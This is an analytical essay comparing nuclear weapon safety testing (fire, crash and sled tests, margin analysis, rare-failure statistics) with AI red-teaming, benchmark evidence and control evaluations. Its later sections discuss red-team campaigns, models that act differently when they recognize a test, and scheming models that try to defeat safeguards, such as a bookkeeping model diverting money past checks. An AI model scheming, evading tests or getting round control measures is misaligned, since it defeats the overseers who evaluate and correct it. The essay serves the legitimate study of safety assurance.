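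Brewer warned in 2009 that people tend to overestimate the independence of redundant safeguards, and engineers may do the same. For example, someone checking a colleague's work expects to find few errors and looks less carefully, and factory managers who add inspectors may speed up production because they feel safer. Brewer called multiplying subsystem probabilities "mathematically expedient" and said it required great confidence in how independent the subsystems were.

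In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, raises a more basic objection to calculating safety from the reliability of components. She argues that the calculation assumes that components operate independently, that they behave the same way in the whole system as they do alone, and that there are no feedback loops. When these assumptions fail, an accident can happen even if every component works. When the Mars Polar Lander extended its legs, the movement produced a spurious signal, as engineers expected. The software interpreted the signal as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines too early. Neither the legs nor the software had malfunctioned, so even someone who knew their exact failure rates could not have used them to predict the crash.

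Leveson mainly criticizes modern systems full of software. She calls the three nuclear safety principles "brilliant" and credits the simple mechanical parts that carry them out. Simplicity is probably the best defense of the independence argument, since reviewers can examine most of the ways a few mechanical switches could affect one another. Weaver likewise warns that true independence becomes harder to achieve as designers add complexity.

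In Brewer's 2018 account, Sandia's designers *assert* that a weapon meets the one-in-a-million requirement, relying partly on quality control and expert judgment. Sandia does not present the figure as a measured failure rate. In 1990, Drell and colleagues had called it "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively" that a weapon met the limits in all contingencies. They thought it more useful to find the largest remaining sources of risk and remove them. The most obvious was the age of the stockpile. At the start of 1990, 48% of American nuclear weapons still lacked ENDS and did not meet the safety criteria that Walske had issued in 1968.

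## What fire, crash and impact tests establish

Engineers can test the physical argument that a modern weapon is safe. If it is right, the weak link should fail before the strong link beside it, and the barriers around the detonators should stay closed in a crash. They check this by burning, dropping and crashing weapons with the nuclear material left out.

### What the laboratories test

*Shake, rattle, and roll* (Gibson, 2025) describes this work at Los Alamos, where engineers test single components, subsystems and complete weapons. They leave out the fissile material and often install mock nuclear parts so that the test unit matches the real weapon.

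Much of the testing covers normal environments. Shaker tables push a weapon back and forth with 20,000 to 50,000 pounds of force, sometimes for more than 20 hours, to imitate the wear of thousands of hours of operation. Heating and cooling chambers can run for two years. To simulate accidents, the laboratory has a 25-foot drop tower that pulls an object down faster than gravity would, so the impact matches a fall from a greater height. Engineers also apply several stresses at once, since a real accident may combine them.

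Sandia National Laboratories runs the large fire tests. Its *Fire Testing Capabilities* describes a seven-story cell with water-cooled walls for fires in calm air, and another facility that adds wind, which makes a fire more intense. The cell makes fires repeatable. Sandia's *Sandia flame cell tests, tames Godzilla-style fire* explains that even a light wind outdoors can tilt the flames, so two fires with the same fuel may heat an object quite differently.

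Instruments on the test unit record acceleration, strain, force and temperature. A vibration test at Los Alamos commonly uses more than 100 data channels. These measurements show what happened to the parts that are supposed to prevent a nuclear yield, but they cannot show whether a weapon would have produced one, because the test unit has no fissile material.

### A bomb on a rocket sled

On March 9, 2016, Sandia National Laboratories crashed a mock B61-12, an air-dropped bomb, nose-first into a wall of steel and concrete. The lab's *Sled track simulates high-speed accident in B61-12 test* reports that rocket motors drove a sled carrying the bomb along a 10,000-foot track, and the sled released it just before the wall. The bomb contained its standard components, including explosives, but no plutonium or enriched uranium. AD&P's *Crash Testing to the Max* (2016) adds that it flew freely for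 73 feet and hit the wall at 382 feet per second, or 260 miles per hour. Without air resistance, an object would have to fall about 2,270 feet to reach that speed.

The preparations took more than a year. Three months before the crash, the team sent a shell of the same weight down the track to confirm that the sled would reach the right speed. In impact tests in 2014 and 2015, the sled had hit a stationary bomb, and cables had carried the data. This time the bomb was moving and couldn't trail cables, so the engineers built a recorder that could fit inside the bomb and survive the crash. The recorder's battery could have ignited the rocket motors if a stray electrical path had connected them, so the team put several barriers in between, much as weapon designers do with detonators.

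Sandia's engineers wanted the test to show how the bomb's safety features performed and to provide data for calibrating a computer model that predicts the effects of other accidents. They were still analyzing the data when Sandia announced that the test had met expectations, and the announcement includes no measurements from inside the bomb.

The result applies most directly to one bomb that hit one wall at one speed and angle. A glancing blow at half the speed might stress the barriers in a different place.

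### A warhead in a fuel fire

The W80-4 is a warhead for a new cruise missile that bombers will carry. Livermore and Sandia have heated complete test units of it in at least two ways, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Livermore, Sandia complete second temperature test of W80-4 warhead* (2023). In the summer of 2022, they heated one unit at an intermediate rate at Livermore's Site 300. On April 5, 2023, they surrounded another with burning fuel at Sandia's cross-wind facility, which heated it quickly from all sides. Livermore had not taken part in such a fire test for more than three decades.

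Both tests were meant to show how the warhead responds across a range of temperatures and to supply data for checking computer models. Using two heating rates makes sense because slower heating gives heat time to travel along metal parts and reach the strong and weak links in a different order. The laboratories planned two more heating tests.

Besides running fire tests, Sandia dropped a W80-4 in 2022 to simulate a mechanical accident, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Nuclear Deterrence*. Sandia Lab News' *Labs Accomplishments* (2026), which covers fiscal year 2025, reports 15 further ground-test activities on complete W80-4 units with hardware from the final design stage. The tests included accident conditions, and a photograph shows a simulated lightning strike on a test unit. The team collected the results as evidence for the warhead's final design review, which it scheduled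 for fiscal year 2026.

The W87-1, a warhead for the new Sentinel missile, is at an earlier stage. Sandia Lab News' *Innovations propelling the nuclear deterrence mission*, from July 2025, describes the drop tests that began its safety assessment for mechanical accidents. Wind can turn a falling unit, so engineers 3D-printed a disposable fixture to guide it to impact. This made it easier to compare the result with a calculation for a particular angle.

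Sandia completed the qualification reviews and the flight and ground tests for the B61-13, a close relative of the B61-12, in only eight months. Sandia Lab News doesn't say whether any of the ground tests simulated accidents. The team could probably reuse much of the evidence for the B61-12.

### Accidents that happen only in a computer

Engineers use the test data mainly to improve models that predict how safety components behave in accidents nobody has staged. They predict the result of a test, run the test, compare the two and correct the model. John Sichler, who led a B61-12 design team at Sandia, said that the engineers would use their models to predict how the safety components behave in many accidents "without actually conducting tests".

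Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia conducts next-level test for secure transportation vehicle* describes a crash test of the Mobile Guardian Transporter, a trailer designed to carry nuclear weapons on public roads. In the fall of 2025, rockets drove the trailer into a barrier with mock weapons aboard, while nearly 500 data channels and about three dozen cameras recorded the crash. The program's only other full-scale crash test, a side impact in 2020, used an earlier prototype. The Sandia team will use the data to build a simulation tool for "many different crash environments", including those that matter for nuclear safety.

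Fire models need to be checked against measurements from real fires. To calculate how hot a strong link gets, an engineer must first know how much heat the fire delivers to the outside of the weapon. In one series of tests, Sandia National Laboratories burned four open pools of fuel and measured the heat reaching an object the size of a weapon.

A small exercise in *Surety Technical Basis Development* (Pasik, 2015) shows how engineers can use a model to search for the worst accident. A student intern at Sandia simulated dropping a bolted container at five angles and a range of speeds to see which of three metals would keep it intact. Across the five angles, the lowest drop that broke the container was 0.5 meters for aluminum, 0.9 meters for titanium and 175 meters for stainless steel. Titanium was the strongest and steel the weakest by the usual measure, the stress at which a metal starts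 to deform permanently, but the steel could stretch ten times as far before breaking.

The intern kept the model coarse so that it would run quickly enough for a search. Dropping real containers at every combination of angle and speed would have cost more, but the search's results depend on how well the model represents breaking metal. The search also covers only five angles, 30 degrees apart, so it might miss a weakness between them.

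Engineers can predict the results of some untested crashes because the same physical laws apply to steel at 200 miles per hour as at 260. That doesn't justify using a model far outside the conditions in which it has been checked. A model adjusted to fit one crash may fit it for the wrong reasons, so a correct prediction made before a test is better evidence than a good fit made afterwards. Predicting untested cases is harder for AI red teams, because a team that has tried two attacks has no comparable law to predict the result of a third.

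Engineers also use models to choose tests. For the B61-12, Sandia National Laboratories combined expert judgment with test data in a probabilistic model of accident conditions occurring together. Engineers planned to use the results to focus experiments and calculations on the combinations that might lead to a nuclear detonation.

Test hardware is also scarce. Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia's unique role in nuclear deterrence* reports that after a review of gaps in knowledge about the W87-1, the program postponed two full-system tests, moved one forward and canceled another because it would not add data needed for that design stage. The engineers chose tests to reduce particular uncertainties, and passing more tests that didn't address them would not have helped.

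### Margin and uncertainty

Engineers judge whether a design is comfortably safe or only barely safe by comparing its margin with its uncertainty, a method called quantification of margins and uncertainties (QMU). *Applying QMU to Nuclear Weapon Stewardship* (Raboin, 2013) explains the method for newcomers at Livermore. The *margin* is the distance between the expected value of some quantity and the value at which something fails. The *uncertainty* combines what engineers don't know about each of those two values. Livermore uses QMU mainly to judge whether a weapon will work, but the arithmetic is the same for a safety feature.

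Here is an invented example. Suppose that a strong link fails at 1,100°F, give or take 80°F. A computer model predicts that when the weak link fails in the worst credible fire, the strong link will have reached 500°F, give or take 150°F. Each "give or take" is one standard deviation, and the two errors are independent. Then

$$\text{margin} = 1100 - 500 = 600, \qquad \text{uncertainty} = \sqrt{80^2 + 150^2} = 170,$$

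and the margin is about 3.5 times the uncertainty. Raboin treats a ratio above 3 as high confidence and a ratio below 2 as low enough to need more study.

The engineers now run a fire test and use the results to improve the model. It still predicts 500°F but is accurate to within 60°F, so the uncertainty falls to 100°F and the ratio rises to 6. The weapon is no safer than before, but the engineers have a stronger case that it is safe.

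It is tempting to turn these ratios into probabilities. If both errors follow a bell curve, the results are as follows:

| | Margin | Uncertainty | Ratio | Probability that the strong link fails first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fire test | 600°F | 170°F | 3.5 | About 1 in 4,800 |
| After the fire test | 600°F | 100°F | 6 | About 1 in a billion |

A ratio of about 4.75 would correspond to one in a million. But the figure of one in a billion depends on the far end of the bell curve, and a handful of fires is too few to establish how the errors are distributed there. Suppose that one accident in 10,000 knocks the two links apart, so that the strong link heats up first and fails while the weapon can still work. The real probability that the strong link fails first is then at least one in 10,000, which is 100 times Walske's limit for a detonation. The model assumes that the links are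 side by side, so its ratio would still be 6 and would not reflect this risk. Other safeguards might still prevent a detonation.

Raboin's paper lists "unknown-unknowns" among the uncertainties and advises engineers to make their estimates conservative. The basic ratio covers a single way of failing, so engineers need other methods when several failures can interact. They must also calculate the ratio for the worst conditions in the weapon's planned life, however rare those conditions are. In the notation of the house with twenty windows, the method ignores $p(s)$ and uses the largest $f(s)$ among the conditions that the engineers have thought of.

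### When experiments measured the yield

One kind of safety test did measure nuclear yield directly. In the 1950s, the United States detonated the high explosive in nuclear devices at a single point, as an accident might, with fissile material in place. According to the Nevada National Security Site (2023), the standard at the time was "zero yield", meaning no detectable release of nuclear energy. The later limit of four pounds of TNT is slightly more lenient. The United States conducted 33 safety experiments in Nevada between 1955 and 1958, nearly all to find out whether an accident could set off a nuclear explosion.

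Some of the nuclear safety experiments had bad results. Designers expected the Pascal-A test of July 1957 to yield the equivalent of one or two pounds of TNT. The Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site on the history of nuclear testing, puts the actual yield at 55 tons, more than 50,000 times the prediction. The largest yield in any of the safety experiments was 500 tons.

Pascal-A tested a calculation of what a weapon's nuclear parts would do, and no crash test of a mock weapon could have revealed the error in it. The sled test of the B61-12 could show that a barrier had broken or a switch had closed, but the engineers would still have to calculate what the nuclear parts would have done.

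Even these tests didn't measure a probability of one in a million. Each test started the detonation at a chosen point in a particular device, but an accident might start it elsewhere, so engineers still needed a calculation to argue that they had chosen the worst point.

The United States stopped nuclear testing from 1958 to 1961 under a moratorium. Thorn and Westervelt's *Hydronuclear Experiments* describes how Los Alamos kept studying one-point safety during the moratorium with experiments that released little or no nuclear energy. The experiments exposed problems in several weapons of the period. Some of the necessary design changes had to wait until full testing resumed at the end of 1961.

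The United States has not conducted a nuclear test since 1992. Designers have since relied on old test data, computer simulations and new experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Science-Based Stockpile Stewardship* (2025) explains that the W80-4 and W87-1 use nuclear designs that the country tested before 1992, and that the laboratory can certify them for normal and abnormal environments without another nuclear test. Researchers are running full-system tests and hundreds of smaller ones to check the models used for that certification.

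Modern calculations are far better than those of 1957, and designers can check them against earlier tests that gave unexpected results. But an error like the one in Pascal-A would now have to be found without a nuclear test, and designers have good reason to stay close to nuclear designs that have been tested. No failure rate had been measured even before testing ended in 1992. Raboin writes that there were too few tests to measure the reliability of a weapon's nuclear package. In their reports to the Defense Department, the laboratories simply assert that this reliability is 100%.

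### Why safety can't be "tested in"

Donnell argues that nobody can "test-in" safety, for three reasons. Destroying weapons in accident tests is prohibitively expensive. The facilities to create some accident conditions don't exist. And even if every test were possible, no number of tests would be enough, because the range of possible accidents is too uncertain.

The first two reasons are practical. Cost is clearly a serious limit, since the transporter crash took about a year and a half of planning and some 200 Sandia employees. A government could spend more and build more, but that would not remove the third reason.

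Donnell advises designers to expect four hazards in a single accident: fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity. These can occur in 24 different orders. If each has ten levels of severity, there are 240,000 different accidents, without counting variations in the direction of the impact or the place where the fire starts. Even testing each accident once would not show how every weapon would respond, because two weapons might respond differently to the same accident.

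Because a weak link fails at the same temperature whatever heats it, engineers don't need to test every kind of fire. They need to confirm that temperature, check that the links heat up in the right order in some very different fires, and look for accidents in which the weak link would not fail as expected. A few tests can cover much of this. Tests can also show that a design is wrong, as Sandia's did when it burned circuit boards in the 1960s.

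Testing destroys the weapon, so engineers must infer how a warhead in service would behave in a fire from the fact that the factory built it in the same way as the test unit. Donnell therefore relies heavily on production controls. Designers mark the features critical to nuclear safety, and the factory applies stricter checks to their materials, manufacture and any design changes. Later destructive tests on weapons from the stockpile provide "some confirmation" that the parts still perform as expected.

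Charlie Hamann, an engineering group leader at Livermore, seems to disagree with Donnell about the importance of tests. In the ExchangeMonitor report, he calls the W80-4 system tests "the primary basis for nuclear safety certification". The two views are compatible if Hamann means that the tests are the main evidence that the warhead responds to fire as its designers predicted. The tests can't be the source of the one-in-a-million figure. Two or even twenty fires may show that the weak link loses its function in time, but the step from there to one in a million depends on the physical argument and on the engineers' judgment that the safeguards fail independently.

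## How small a probability a clean test record can support

A short calculation gives the number of clean tests needed to support a claimed probability of one in a million. The same calculation applies to a red team that repeatedly attacks an AI system without success.

### The rule of three

Suppose that a system fails with probability $p$ on each trial and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through $n$ trials without a failure is then $(1-p)^n$. The larger $p$ is, the luckier a clean record would be. By convention, statisticians stop believing in luck when its chance falls below 5%, so they look for the value of $p$ that gives a clean record a chance of exactly 5%:

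$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this value of $p$ the 95% upper limit on the failure probability. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the $3/n$ version to surgeons who have not yet seen a disastrous complication. A surgeon who has performed 100 operations without a death can rule out, with 95% confidence, a death rate above about 3%, but cannot rule out a rate of 2%.

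Supporting a limit of one in a thousand takes 2,995 clean trials, and supporting a limit of one in a million takes about 3 million. Weapons engineers would need 2,995 trials for each of the two safety subsystems, and they cannot run even that many.

The limit is not an estimate of the failure probability. A system that fails on average once in 10,000 trials has a 74% chance of passing 3,000 in a row, and a perfect system would also pass them all, so testers can't distinguish the two from a clean record alone. The "95%" is also not the chance that the true probability is below the limit, because that chance depends partly on what people knew about the system before the tests.

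### Thirty-two accidents without a nuclear yield

The history of American nuclear weapon accidents looks like a clean test record. The Department of Defense's *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons 1950-1980* describes 32 accidents, none of which produced a nuclear yield. With $n = 32$, the upper limit is 8.9%, so the record, taken alone, supports a claim that an accident has less than about a 9% chance of causing a nuclear explosion. That is about 90,000 times Walske's limit of one in a million.

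Many of the 32 accidents could not have ended in a nuclear explosion. Unredacted's *Document Friday Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving Nuclear Weapons* (2013) points out that most of them date from the time when fissile material was stored separately from the weapons. The Defense Department lists 22 accidents up to March 1961, and in 14 of those no weapon had its nuclear material installed. One of the 14 was a bomber that vanished over the Mediterranean in 1956 with two capsules of nuclear material aboard but no bombs. Excluding these 14 cases leaves at most 18 accidents and raises the limit to 15%. If each of the 18 had had a one-in-twenty chance of a nuclear yield, the country would still have had a 40% chance of a clean record.

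The count also depends on what officials treat as an accident. *How Many Broken Arrows?* (Maggelet and Oskins, 2014) reports that the official list grew from 17 accidents in 1968 to 27 in 1977 and later to 32. It also reports that the list still omits four failed launches of Thor missiles at Johnston Island in 1962. Adding those four to the 32 would lower the limit to 8%. The department's researchers also left out a 1966 incident in which a warhead fell about eight feet and was dented. Counting every dented warhead would have lowered the limit further, even though the weapons would have been no safer.

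Counting weapons instead of accidents would have a similar effect. The bomber that burned in Indiana in 1964 carried five weapons, according to Donnell, but because they went through the same fire, they were not five independent trials. Most of the record also concerns old designs, since 22 of the 32 accidents happened years before Sandia's engineers devised the modern system of strong and weak links.

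### When the limit holds

The rule of three assumes independent trials, a fixed failure probability and test conditions that represent real ones. AI testers can easily violate all three assumptions.

A red team that submits the same attack 3,000 times to a program that always responds the same way to the same input has effectively run one trial. Small variations in the wording help only if they could change the outcome.

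If the failure probability varies from trial to trial, the limit still holds for the average over the trials, but it may be far too low for a particular condition. If only three of 3,000 clean trials covered some rare condition, the limit is 0.1% for the average but 63% for that condition.

The last assumption is usually the hardest to defend. Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, notes that developers normally test a model on examples drawn at random from the same collection as its training data, but in use the model will meet situations unlike any in that collection. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance for a general-purpose model, because its possible inputs and outputs are effectively unlimited.

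### A hundred thousand years of testing

Aviation engineers faced this problem when computers began to fly aircraft. The usual requirement for civil airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli asked how long it would take to check such a requirement by running the system and waiting for it to fail.

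Their example is a flight computer with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours before its first failure. The expected wait depends on how many copies the testers run at once:

| Copies on test | Expected wait for the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

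Butler and Finelli thought that budgets would rarely allow more than ten copies. By the rule of three, supporting the requirement at 95% confidence would take a clean record three times as long as the waits in the table.

The number of trials matters, though, not the number of years. If a system receives one input a month in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second, testing would take only about 16 days. A flight computer receives ten or more inputs a second in service, so its testers can't save time this way. AI testers can often automate attacks and run them in parallel, so 3 million trials may be feasible.

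Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence now depends more on whether the test setup is realistic and whether the program that judges the results is correct. For example, if an automated judge notices only one harmful action in ten, the upper limit on the probability of a harmful action is ten times what the rule of three gives.

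Testers usually fix the bugs they find, so another approach is to project the improvement forward. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first bug was removed to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and finding the last would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause the most failures show up first, so each later one takes longer to find, and removing it reduces the failure rate by less.

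Fixing a system also makes its earlier test record weaker evidence of its safety. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much worse a bad fix could make a system, and that a long new run without failures seems to be the only way to gain confidence in a fix. An AI developer who patches a safeguard after a successful attack therefore can't simply add the new clean trials to the old ones.

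Weapon designers multiply the failure probabilities of separate subsystems, but this doesn't avoid the problem, because tests can't establish that the failures are independent at such low rates. Butler and Finelli imagine programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If they failed independently, two would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If the real rate of joint failures were a thousand times higher, a century of testing would probably not reveal one. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

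### What prior knowledge can add

People usually know something about a system before they test it. In a chapter of Ahn, Davydov and colleagues' *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015), Elise Rowan explains that analysts of nuclear weapon risk make up for the lack of data by dividing the system into parts they can test or model. Experts disagree about how far to trust the resulting extrapolations.

Littlewood and Strigini calculated how much such knowledge would have to contribute. They began with an observer who has no prior opinion about a program and watches it run for $t_0$ hours without failing. Under one way of representing this ignorance, the chance that it runs for a further $t$ hours is

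$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

An observer who has watched a program run for some time without failure should give even odds that it will run for as long again without failure. The observer would therefore have to watch a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on a billion more.

An observer with a prior opinion can reach the goal sooner, but nearly all of the final confidence then comes from that opinion. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, the requirement is a 50% chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts 1,000 hours. To meet the requirement, the observer must believe before the test that the chance is already 46%. The 1,000 hours without failure raise it to 50%.

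A good record with earlier products doesn't add much either. If a development method has succeeded all $n$ times it was used, and the observer started with no opinion about it, the expected chance of success next time is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. After ten successes, the expected chance of failure is still one in twelve.

Stronger prior knowledge has to come from understanding why the system works. Mechanical engineers can build a part to withstand much more than ordinary use, which makes sense because more stress usually means more damage. Littlewood and Strigini argue that software lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of events, and there may be no quantity like temperature that testers can push beyond the normal range. An AI model can likewise refuse 1,000 versions of a request and accept the next. A weapon designer can know the melting point of a weak link, but nobody yet has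 that kind of evidence about how a large AI model will behave.

The designer could still be wrong, and even a small doubt can dominate the result. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) argues that people can rarely be certain of a safety claim, so they should treat their confidence in it formally. In an invented example, engineers are 90% sure that a weapon has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a nuclear yield in an accident. They see a 10% chance that they have misunderstood the design and the true figure is one in twenty. The weapon then comes through 18 accidents without a nuclear yield. This outcome is only 0.4 times as likely if the design is bad as if it is good, so their confidence in the design rises from 90% to 96%.

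However, the chance of an explosion in the next accident, averaged over both possibilities, is about one in 500, and almost all of it comes from the remaining 4% of doubt. To bring the average down to two in a million, the engineers would have to reduce their doubt to one in 50,000, which they can't do with a record of 18 accidents.

Littlewood and Strigini report that, under UK nuclear regulators' draft guidelines, nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. In 2011 the two researchers denied having proposed any such universal limit themselves, since what engineers can show depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it.

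### The evidential ceiling of a red-team test

The factor of 0.4 in the weapon example is a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of a result if the system is dangerous divided by the probability of the same result if the system is acceptable. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 paper from APIsec Research Labs, Kaur uses this ratio to work out what red-team tests of AI models can show. The paper deals mainly with *benchmarks*, fixed collections of prompts used to test whether a model will produce harmful output, but the arithmetic also applies to attacks on safeguards.

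Kaur defines the *evidential ceiling* of a test as the largest factor by which one result can change the odds that a model is dangerous, given a fixed testing budget. Let $p_u$ be the harm rate of an unsafe model and $p_s$ the rate of an acceptable one. If $n$ independent prompts produce no harm, the likelihood ratio is

$$\Lambda_0 = \left(\frac{1-p_u}{1-p_s}\right)^n,$$

and the evidence for safety is $|\log_2 \Lambda_0|$ bits, where each bit halves the odds that the model is dangerous. For a benchmark, a clean result at the largest affordable $n$ sets the ceiling on evidence for safety. No later rescoring or repackaging of the results can raise it.

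In most of the examples, the acceptable model is half as harmful as the unsafe one, because Kaur finds that safety reports most often claim a 50% reduction. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 prompts. If the unsafe model produces harm once in 1,000 prompts and the acceptable one once in 2,000, a clean result is 0.77 times as likely from the unsafe model as from the acceptable one, which amounts to 0.38 bits of evidence. Someone who started with even odds would still think the model 43% likely to be the unsafe one. If the rates are instead one in 100 and one in 200, a clean result gives 3.8 bits and cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nearly 14.

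Kaur also compares a clean result with a single harmful output. At the lower rate, one harmful output provides 0.63 bits of evidence and a clean result provides 0.38. At the higher rate, one harmful output provides 2.8 bits and a clean result provides 3.8. An unsafe model with the higher rate, one harmful output in 100 prompts, should produce about five in 520, so seeing only one is also evidence that the model is the safer of the two.

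With a budget of $N$ prompts, a clean result can cut the odds by a chosen factor only if the unsafe rate is above a minimum. If $\tau$ is the required ratio and $r = p_s/p_u$, the minimum is approximately

$$p_{\min} \approx \frac{-\ln \tau}{N(1-r)}.$$

Kaur takes 100,000 prompts as the largest feasible benchmark. With that many prompts, 1.4 in 100,000 is the smallest harm rate whose odds a clean result would halve. A clean result is overwhelming evidence (72 bits) against a harm rate of one in 1,000, but a model that produces harm once in 100,000 prompts on average would still pass 37% of the time.

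Kaur turns this into a list of how many clean prompts each kind of claim requires:

| Claim | Unsafe rate 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of danger fall by half | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| An unsafe model passes less than 5% of the time | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 10 | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds fall by a factor of 100 | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

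The row for a 5% pass rate is the rule of three again. The right factor for the other rows depends on the stakes. A regulator who starts with even odds, and thinks releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, should demand a factor of 100.

### Eight test suites

Kaur then compared eight published test suites with these requirements. If the unsafe rate is one in 100, seven of the eight have the 299 prompts needed to keep the pass rate of unsafe models below 5%. If it is one in 1,000, none has enough. At that rate, an unsafe model would get through AdvBench without a harmful output 59% of the time, and through the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts, 12% of the time.

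Comparing two models is harder than setting a limit for one. Testers would need about 3,700 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the harm rate from 1% to 0.5%. The eight suites would detect that fall between 15% and 59% of the time.

Kaur's audit compares the suites by size. Kaur assumed the harm rates, and the only figure specific to each suite is its number of items. The suites also don't all measure the same thing. The smallest uses 250 harmless prompts to check whether models refuse too much, and the largest is a multiple-choice test of knowledge about safety. Kaur acknowledges all this and defends the comparison by arguing that developers cite all eight to support similar claims. The rule of three is enough to support the broad conclusion that such suites can provide some evidence about common harms and almost none about very rare ones.

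A clean record probably supports even less than this, because many prompts in a benchmark are variations on a few templates. If prompts come in groups of 25 and the results within a group have a correlation of 0.1, then 520 prompts carry about as much information as 153 independent ones. Benchmarks also differ from ordinary use. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. This doesn't show how similar the benchmarks are to real attacks, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of those.

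### Why attack success is the wrong measure

A skilled red team can do much better than a fixed list of prompts. Let $q_1$ be the probability that a red team's procedure gets harmful behavior from an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it does so from an acceptable one. If the procedure fails to produce harm, the evidence for safety is

$$\kappa = \left|\log_2 \frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}\right| \text{ bits.}$$

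Suppose a red team succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then provides 3.17 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable, which cuts the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same evidence if the unsafe rate were one in 1,000.

If a second red team succeeds 90% of the time against both safe and unsafe models, its attack success rate against unsafe models is just as high as the first team's, but its failed campaigns give no evidence of safety because failure is equally likely with either kind of model. If its rates are 90% against unsafe models and 85% against safe ones, five failed campaigns together give less evidence than one by the first red team. These figures are illustrations, and Kaur did not measure them for any actual red team.

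A trial here is a whole campaign of attempts. An expert who makes 100 attempts, adjusting each based on the last, has run one trial, and a second trial would require someone to start from scratch. Counting the attempts separately would make the evidence look up to 100 times stronger than it is. Kaur considers this the most likely way for evaluators to misuse the method in their own favor.

To measure $q_1$, testers need a model they know to be dangerous, so they can see how often the red team exposes it. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the result. Measuring $q_0$ is harder because it requires a model known to be acceptable. If testers can only put an upper limit on $q_0$, they can still calculate a minimum strength for the evidence.

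Kaur claims no mathematical novelty, since the underlying limit dates from 1983, and leaves open how to combine red-team results with other kinds of evidence. The most important open question, according to Kaur, is whether adaptive attacks could find very rare harms with far fewer trials than the paper's formulas require. Such attacks might achieve less than expected against a model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test, because every result would then depend on the same decision by the model, and repeating the test would add little.

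## What a control evaluation measures

A control evaluation is supposed to produce an upper limit on the harm a model could do if it tried, given the safeguards around it. Testers observe how much harm a red team managed to do in a test, so they need an argument to get from that result to the limit.

### Four steps

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from an AI safety research group, divides the work into four steps:

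1. The testers choose a measure of risk. It can be a yes-or-no event or a count, such as the number of hidden flaws a model plants in its company's code each month.
2. They build a proxy task, an exercise that resembles the work needed to cause that harm or contains easier parts of it.
3. They elicit the strongest performance they can. *Elicitation* means getting a model to show its full ability at a task, by prompting, tools or further training. In a control evaluation, a red team devises attacks and has the model carry them out against the safeguards.
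4. They extrapolate from the proxy task to the real deployment and estimate a limit on the original measure.

Suppose a company wants a model to do its bookkeeping. The measure of risk might be the probability that the model diverts more than $1 million within a year. The proxy task could use a copy of the accounting system with fictitious accounts. The red team would have the model try to divert money past the company's checks. If the best strategy works in 1% of attempts, the testers still have to work out what this implies for a year of real payments.

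Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024), in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, propose running the search for attacks as a contest. A blue team explains why the safeguards are sufficient. The red team proposes an attack and a test of it, and a judge decides whether the proposal is fair and the harm serious. If the attack works, the blue team has to improve the safeguards, and a new round begins. The company may deploy the model once the red team has no further proposals that the judge accepts. Nobody had tried this process extensively when they proposed it, and a capable model might still think of attacks after the red team has run out of ideas.

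### Why the red team assumes bad intent

Balesni and colleagues use "scheming" for the covert, strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, and they split the risk from it into three factors:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{can scheme}) \times P(\text{will scheme} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{will scheme}).$$

A control evaluation addresses only the last factor. Balesni and colleagues think that research on whether a model *will* scheme is too immature to be the core of a safety case, and that any numerical estimate of the risk would very likely be miscalibrated. The red team therefore assumes the first two factors are 1. Since no probability exceeds 1, this can't understate the risk. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* makes this assumption a standard for developers, whose safeguards should prevent unacceptable outcomes even if a misaligned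 model deliberately tries to defeat them.

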